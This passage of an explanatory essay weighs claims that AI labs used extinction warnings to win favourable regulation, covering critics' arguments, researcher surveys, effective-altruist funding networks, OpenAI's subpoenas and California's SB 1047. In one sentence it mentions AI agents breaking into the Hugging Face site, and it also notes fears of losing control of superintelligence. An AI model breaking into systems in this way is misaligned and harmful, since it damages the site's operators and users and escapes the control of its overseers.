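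Ng also objected to compute thresholds, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A small motor can run machinery in a bioweapons lab as well as a large one. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses, such as medical devices, and to place heavier duties on products with more users. The comparison works for harms that a small model can cause, but less well for dangers that only the most capable models would pose, because developers have usually needed more computation to build those.

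Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagreed with them about how dangerous AI was. In posts on X in October 2023, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He thought Hinton and Bengio were helping them without meaning to, by giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He warned that a few companies would control AI if the campaign succeeded.

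LeCun's version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require the academics to be lying. It still needs evidence that the three executives warned of extinction *in order to* win restrictive rules, and the only evidence in his posts was that they were lobbying.

### What technology executives said in public

Ng's account holds only if large technology companies promoted the fear. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, checked this in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024 by collecting what the leaders of the most valuable technology companies had said about extinction. He found that Elon Musk was the only current leader among them who had explicitly said AI could cause it.

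Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and in 2024 he said nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing such risks. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought the danger was overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question.

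Partial exceptions included Sundar Pichai of Google, who said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement. Bill Gates also signed, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020.

Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, with LeCun and other Facebook researchers as backup. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. On this account, at least one large company thought talk of extinction was likely to attract regulation it did not want.

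Lovely asks why more executives didn't join in if the fear served their interests. It may have served only some of them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who can pay, so it would lose customers under a rule that kept developers out of the market. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google owned DeepMind, so both could have benefited from a barrier to entry while others gave the warnings. Lovely's evidence refutes the claim that big technology companies as a group spread the fear, but not the narrower charge against the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

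Two of those three later acted in ways that fit the narrower charge badly. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and he did not mention extinction in his September 2024 essay on the future of AI. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Legislators in Europe and California were working on AI laws in this period, so an executive using fear to win regulation would have had good reason to continue.

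A reader of Lovely's article suggested another explanation: Altman had played up extinction to attract money and support for OpenAI, then dropped the subject once it got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015. If the reader was right, the early warnings were partly marketing, which is different from seeking regulatory capture.

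### What the accusers stood to gain

When The Decoder reported that LeCun had not signed the statement, it noted that Meta was developing the LLaMA models and had an open-source policy. A licensing agency wary of open-weight models would have threatened that policy directly. LeCun was therefore accusing Meta's competitors of seeking rules that would have hurt Meta. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, so the open-source side of the dispute did not consist only of small developers.

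Andreessen's firm makes its money by investing in start-ups, and in December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Fortune (2023) reported that he had repeated the bootlegger argument in an interview with one of the firm's partners, on a podcast the firm sponsored. Ng runs AI Fund, which sets up and finances AI companies. He proposed rules to the Senate under which duties would increase with the number of users, which would have spared most start-ups.

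All three accusers stood to gain if legislators ignored the labs' warnings, but no public document shows that they made the accusation for that reason. LeCun's doubts about AI takeover go back at least to the 2014 meeting, long before Meta had a LLaMA model to defend, although Facebook already employed him. An investor in AI start-ups would probably call licensing a cartel whether or not it was one, so Andreessen's word on the labs' motives is weak evidence without other support, as is Altman's word on the need for a licence.

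### How Hinton, Hassabis and Bengio replied

Hinton answered Ng on X within days of the interview. He wrote that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat to human existence, and that this did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. He was right about his own case, since he gave up a post at one of the companies that would profit under Ng's theory. But Andreessen and LeCun could agree that Hinton was sincere and still say that executives were using him.

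Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He wanted countries to start discussing rules for very powerful AI well before the dangers arrived. He would have said this whether or not the accusation was true, so it is weak evidence either way.

Bengio gave a fuller answer in an essay in July 2024. He accepted that open models had brought large benefits, but he thought releasing a system capable of mass harm would hand it to anyone who wanted to misuse it. He did not want any company, whether OpenAI or Meta, to decide alone whether to release such a system, a position that a lab trying to control its own regulation would be unlikely to welcome.

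### The objection about power and distraction

Other critics objected to the statement without accusing anyone of lying. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published their reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day the statement appeared. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They accepted that a future AI might conceivably wipe out humanity, but doubted that preventing this should be a global priority.

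They argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause any harm a rogue AI could, and much sooner. They said that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. They thought most signatories probably believed the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They concluded that, in that case, harms AI was already causing should come first.

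The authors also worried that the industry leaders who had signed were the people best placed to use AI to gain wealth and control, and that the regulations these leaders had proposed would "further cement their power". Critics who allege regulatory capture also say such rules would benefit industry leaders, but the authors made no claim about anyone's sincerity. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers had made a similar objection two months earlier, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They thought talk of hypothetical dangers drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

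The urgency of other problems is not by itself a good reason to put off work on a distant danger, since that work may take a long time. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made this point in the press release by noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He also listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks people were already dealing with.

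There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers in mid-2024 to pick likely harms from a list, and compared their answers with those of the British public in 2023. Both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Evidently, people were still concerned about present harms after a year or so of headlines about extinction. But Ng and others were more worried about legislators' limited time, which the survey didn't measure.

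### How many researchers share the concern

If the fear of extinction came mainly from the labs' public relations, few researchers elsewhere should share it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

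Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered a general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The researchers disagreed too widely for either the labs or their critics to appeal to an expert consensus.

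Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought they took the doomers' perspective for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that check may not detect people who declined because of their opinions. Grace had also signed the extinction statement.

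AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ*, noting that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the fourth. The group had found a similar median in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Altman asked Congress to regulate AI. This timing is evidence against the view that the labs' 2023 warnings created the fear.

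O'Donovan and colleagues received 4,260 usable responses to their survey. When they asked what *one* thing most worried people about AI, only about 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. Karanam adds, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the 3 per cent share was much the same in universities and in industry, and that a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI.

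The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3 per cent figure covers only those who put extinction first, so it doesn't measure how many take it seriously. Together the surveys suggest that at least a sizeable minority of researchers think the danger is real, but very few rank it first. The executives who signed the statement therefore did not invent the concern, but they gave it much more prominence than most researchers did.

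Both surveys are also getting old. Researchers answered them before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and their views may have moved since then.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Hinton and Bengio have gone further than the 2023 statement. In October 2025 both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Turning Point USA reported that the statement had drawn more than 29,000 signatures. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. A ban would most restrict the labs closest to building such a system, so it is difficult to see Hinton and Bengio as working for those labs, even unwittingly.

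Some of the lab staff who signed in 2023 have also become more specific about the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, by then head of a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took these remarks, made weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, for either a public relations blunder or "fear marketing". Fear can make a product look powerful, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling it would be unlikely to help sell shares. Hubinger's estimate also weakens the argument that the danger can wait because the signatories think it is far off.

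Paul Christiano signed the statement in 2023 as director of a non-profit research centre and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. That month, he warned that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it without more robust safeguards. He now has an interest in protecting the lab, but he had expressed the same general concern before joining its board.

The critics have mostly kept their positions. In July 2025 Ng regretted that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Andreessen's firm has taken its case into electoral politics. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its model in an espionage campaign, LeCun told a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The same month, LeCun announced he was leaving Meta to start his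 own AI company.

Meta had become less enthusiastic about open models by then. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He may have meant it, but a closed model is also easier to charge for, so Meta now faces the same suspicion that LeCun had directed at its rivals.

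## Effective-altruist funders and their policy staff in Washington

Andreessen thought almost anyone with a grant to study AI's dangers was a bootlegger. In October 2023 the news site Politico looked at who was giving out such grants in Washington and repeatedly found the same donor, Open Philanthropy. Its money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

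Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was trying to make Washington worry about long-term catastrophes, and that the resulting policies might benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, two labs with close ties to Open Philanthropy. Later accusers have tended to merge these two points. The evidence of influence is strong, but the evidence that anyone sought it for profit is much weaker.

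### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. This was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government.

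Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and was promoting a licensing framework with Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the framework. Other fellows had gone to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and to two congressional committees important for AI.

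Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an arm's-length foundation.

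Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 only partly supports this. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Not all the fellows were writing AI rules. Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law.

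Zwetsloot also argued that congressional offices need technical staff so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. This is a good point against the accusation. Legislators who depend on the labs for technical knowledge are easier to capture, so an expert paid by a foundation might make capture less likely. The argument is weaker for a fellow who has just left a lab.

### Grants to think tanks and researchers

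Politico reported all the grants below except the one to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | before its 2019 launch |
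| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | November 2025 |

CSET, a technology policy think tank, received more than all the others in the table combined. These grants are a small part of the funder's spending. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total since 2014 at more than $4 billion, and by September 2026 Smith was reporting $7 billion, with $2 billion expected that year. Much of this money goes to global health and farm animal welfare. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024.

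The RAND grants attracted the most suspicion. RAND is a large think tank that advises the American government, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that Alstott had wanted secrecy because the plan wasn't final, and that the grants had no effect on its recommendations.

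RAND may well be right about the recommendations. Alstott was a well-known effective altruist, and a grant that arrived in April is unlikely to have given him the ideas in a detailed plan he was already circulating. Funders tend to pick people who agree with them, so their money can increase the number of people making an argument in Washington without changing anybody's mind. Congress had reason to want to know about that influence, but it is different from paying researchers to say what they don't believe.

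### From Politico to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The critics in Politico's article mostly feared that Congress would regulate AI companies too little. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought legislators might give AI their attention only once and waste it on science fiction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried about bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

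Politico had said that the network was *potentially* benefiting top AI companies. Within weeks, the headline of Naked Capitalism's blog post *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented policies that favoured Silicon Valley as the network's purpose. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several well-funded AI think tanks had just opened in the city, most with links to effective altruism, and that some wanted limits on advanced models.

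Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, made nearly the opposite complaint. In November 2025, a month after accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figures he used to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups concerned with extinction risk. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing that risk, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

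As evidence that this money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that Americans are warier, but not why. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That reply was fair in 2025 but is weaker now. By September 2026, a poll cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) had found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Funded campaigns may have contributed, but so may that summer's news, which included AI agents breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

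In response to Sacks, Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted the technology's benefits. Sacks had his own interest in the argument because his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies. He was still using the phrase in September 2026, when ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had applied it to calls for a slowdown.

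By then, other accusers were saying that the network served one company. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, claimed that an organised movement had helped to stage an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, but thought the researcher's fear was sincere. Pirate Wires put 2025 spending by six grantmakers close to effective altruism at $1.25 billion, and expected it to grow with Anthropic's success. That total is a poor measure of spending on AI because effective altruists also pay for malaria nets.

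Bass (2026) set out the most complete version of this argument in a post that called for a congressional investigation. Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. According to Bass, the foundation was the main funder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Bass argued that as Anthropic grew, the foundation could pay for more articles that frightened people about AI, and for more of the evaluators those people would then demand. Bass concluded that all of these groups needed Anthropic to survive, so nobody should trust them to judge it.

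### The funders' ties to Anthropic

Many of the ties in these accusations are real. Tallinn led the $124 million investment round that launched Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. That September RAND's Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

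Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. A year later he led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had just registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

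The fate of the shares matters more to the accusation than personal connections do. Bankman-Fried's FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying its customers, so safety groups never got that money. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns on his own investment would go back into philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki, he and Tuna moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. About 16 months later, Bass valued it at more than $7.7 billion and said it made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Bass is one of the accusers, but the New York Times also expected the investment to be worth billions when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

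Much more money may come from people at Anthropic. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven founders held about $99 billion in stock and had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, although the company said in its filing that the promise was voluntary and revocable. Anthropic itself has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient is likely to advise some of these donors, though its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

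### Whether a donor can profit from a rule

Unlike Stigler's oil refiners, a donor with no shares in an industry makes no money from a rule that protects it. If such a donor pays for fellows, reports and testimony, and Congress then passes a bad law, the donor has had too much influence. But this isn't capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the industry did not bring about the law.

This describes Open Philanthropy reasonably well in its early years. Berger says it was interested in AI risk about a decade ago, when many people found the subject weird. It gave CSET $55 million two years before Anthropic was founded. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was for safety work and bought no shares, as its spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico. Levine called the idea that the funders or their grantees were acting for money "misguided", and the dates support him for this period.

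A donor with equity is in a different position, even if a foundation holds the shares. On Bass's figure, a rule that raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would add $77 million to the foundation's stake, more than Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in 2024. The transfer removed Moskovitz's motive of personal enrichment but left an institutional one, since people who run foundations usually want more to give away. They may also find it easy to believe that a company funding their grants deserves to succeed.

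An endowment like this should also make a funder nervous about groups that want to stop AI development, since a long pause could cost Anthropic far more than 1 per cent of its value. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is an interested party, and a funder might reject her group because it thinks street protest works badly or a pause is a mistake. Her explanation would be more credible if Coefficient had funded similar groups before the shares became valuable and then dropped them, but she has offered no such comparison.

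Bass is partly right about the incentives in this loop. If one company's shares really do make up most of Good Ventures' assets, a collapse in their price would hurt everyone who depends on its grants. But Moskovitz's Facebook fortune was paying for this work long before his Anthropic shares were worth billions, so the groups would not simply close if the company failed. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false if taken literally. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. That rule doesn't obviously cover a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, so Bass has found a gap in it worth closing.

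Stan (2026) makes a more careful version of the point in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, depends on Coefficient's money. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI will come to depend on how highly investors value AI companies. This dependence could bias the scrutiny even if everyone involved were sincere and nobody had planned it. It would be a problem for OpenAI's critics as well as Anthropic's, since the OpenAI Foundation will also be one of the largest donors.

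### Where grantees and Anthropic disagreed

Members of the network disagreed with Anthropic about licensing in 2023, which is evidence against the claim that the network existed to serve the company. Alstott, Matheny and Paul Scharre, a think-tank researcher who had received an Open Philanthropy grant, all supported licensing. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic might have privately wanted the protection licensing would give it, but no document shows this, and a company that wanted a licence would have had reason not to oppose its allies' campaign.

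Levine went further and told Politico that rules for frontier models would burden the richest labs and give smaller developers an advantage. As with Altman's proposal, developers who stay below the threshold would have that advantage, but those trying to catch the leaders would not.

Tallinn's record fits the accusation even less well. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter asked every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have applied to Anthropic, which he had just helped to launch. The following year, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken, and in October 2026 safety groups attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill.

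Moskovitz has kept some distance too. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quoted at length from the New York Times article on the listing, which reported that he had repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic and AI were moving too fast for society to control. Voicing such worries just before a share sale is an unusual way to protect an investment. Even Transformer, whose article described Anthropic's influence over its potential watchdogs, gets most of its money from Coefficient and disclosed this to readers.

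The funders are still not neutral. People in these groups often share a worldview, move between the same employers and agree with Anthropic on more issues than they disagree on. In October 2025, Coefficient admitted that it provided too large a share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A legislator who hears the same warning from a fellow, a think tank and a non-profit should check whether one donor funds all three before counting them as independent opinions.

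### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI also suspected that safety groups were a front for commercial interests, in this case those of Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competing lab. Musk was suing OpenAI, and according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), at least seven non-profits critical of the company received subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) as part of the case.

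OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog run by Tyler Johnston. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, the documents suggested that Musk was using the group against his rival. Johnston had expected OpenAI's lawyers to contact him, but not to demand a list of every donor, with the date and size of each gift. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received a subpoena at home. The Decoder reported that, according to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, an AI transparency law that Encode had helped to draft. He accused the company of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

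Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. Encode had backed Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI had good reason to find out whether a competitor was secretly paying for that support. But a question about Musk's money would have settled that. It is hard to see why OpenAI needed the names of unrelated donors, or messages about a state transparency law, to defend itself against Musk. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, though it could easily have frightened a group with a handful of staff.

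Skaggs had wanted Horizon's backers disclosed publicly so that anyone could judge whether they had a conflict of interest. A subpoena instead gives the donor list to the company that the group criticises, and donors who might want to work for or invest in that company then have a reason to stop giving.

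## Two California bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

Altman's proposed licence never became a draft law, so judging who would have gained from it is partly guesswork. The California legislature passed two bills on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Each bill defined which developers it covered and what they had to do, and most of the big labs commented on the text. If such rules protect big labs from smaller rivals, the big labs should have wanted them.

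### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on extra data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

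Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for and prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little human oversight, and other harms of similar severity. The bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to publish the protocol with redactions, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

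If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Cloud companies had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

Unlike Altman's proposal, SB 1047 did not require anyone to get permission from the government. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) called licensing "overly invasive" and named Altman as someone who had recommended it.

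### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) set out its first position in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. The letter was headed "Support if amended" and said that "Anthropic does not support SB 1047 in its current form". The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, and said it might support the bill if they made only some.

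Anthropic's main complaint about SB 1047 was that the state could punish a developer for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product launch. It proposed that each company write and publish its own plan, that the state punish lies about the plan, and that a developer share liability if a catastrophe happened partly because its plan was poor.

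Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
| --- | --- |
| Drop the proposed Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but some of its powers went to an existing agency |
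| Limit most enforcement to cases of actual catastrophe | Penalties only for harm or imminent threat, but court orders still possible earlier |
| Consider the quality of the safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Added |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Removed |
| Set a cost floor for fine-tuning, at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | $10 million |
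| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours |

Calvin credited the amendments to talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, so Anthropic was not the only cause of them.

On 21 August, in a letter signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that it now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this". It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The letter described the new text as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and the company still disliked parts of the rules on audits, court orders and whistleblowers.

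Later accounts have simplified Anthropic's position. Lansing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047, but that description leaves out the company's August letter. It would be equally wrong to say that Anthropic endorsed the bill.

Most of Anthropic's requests would have reduced duties on large developers, including itself, as one would expect from a company seeking corrosive capture. But it also wanted to keep a mandatory safety plan and liability for catastrophes, which a company trying to make the bill ineffective would not have accepted. The letters count against the theory that Anthropic wanted a barrier to entry, because it asked for the minimum cost for fine-tuning that exempted smaller developers from the bill.

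The pricing rules are a possible exception. The June version of the bill required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and banned anticompetitive discrimination over price or access. These rules might have helped small customers. Anthropic wanted them removed because they had nothing to do with catastrophes. That is true, but they would also have restricted how Anthropic sold its own models. According to Calvin, start-ups had complained about them too.

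### The start-up and open-weight objection

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the entry-barrier argument to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. It wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay for expensive outside counsel, so the bill would handicap start-ups "to the benefit of big tech". The firm said it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers.

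It gave three reasons why the bill would affect start-ups. The first was that many start-ups, including several it had funded, had already raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff and rent.

The second was that the number of covered models would grow quickly. The firm cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. However, 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. A new model had to exceed 10^26, and Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, said no publicly released model had done so. The firm also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many start-ups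 under the bill. Cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect, because the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, however many operations it used.

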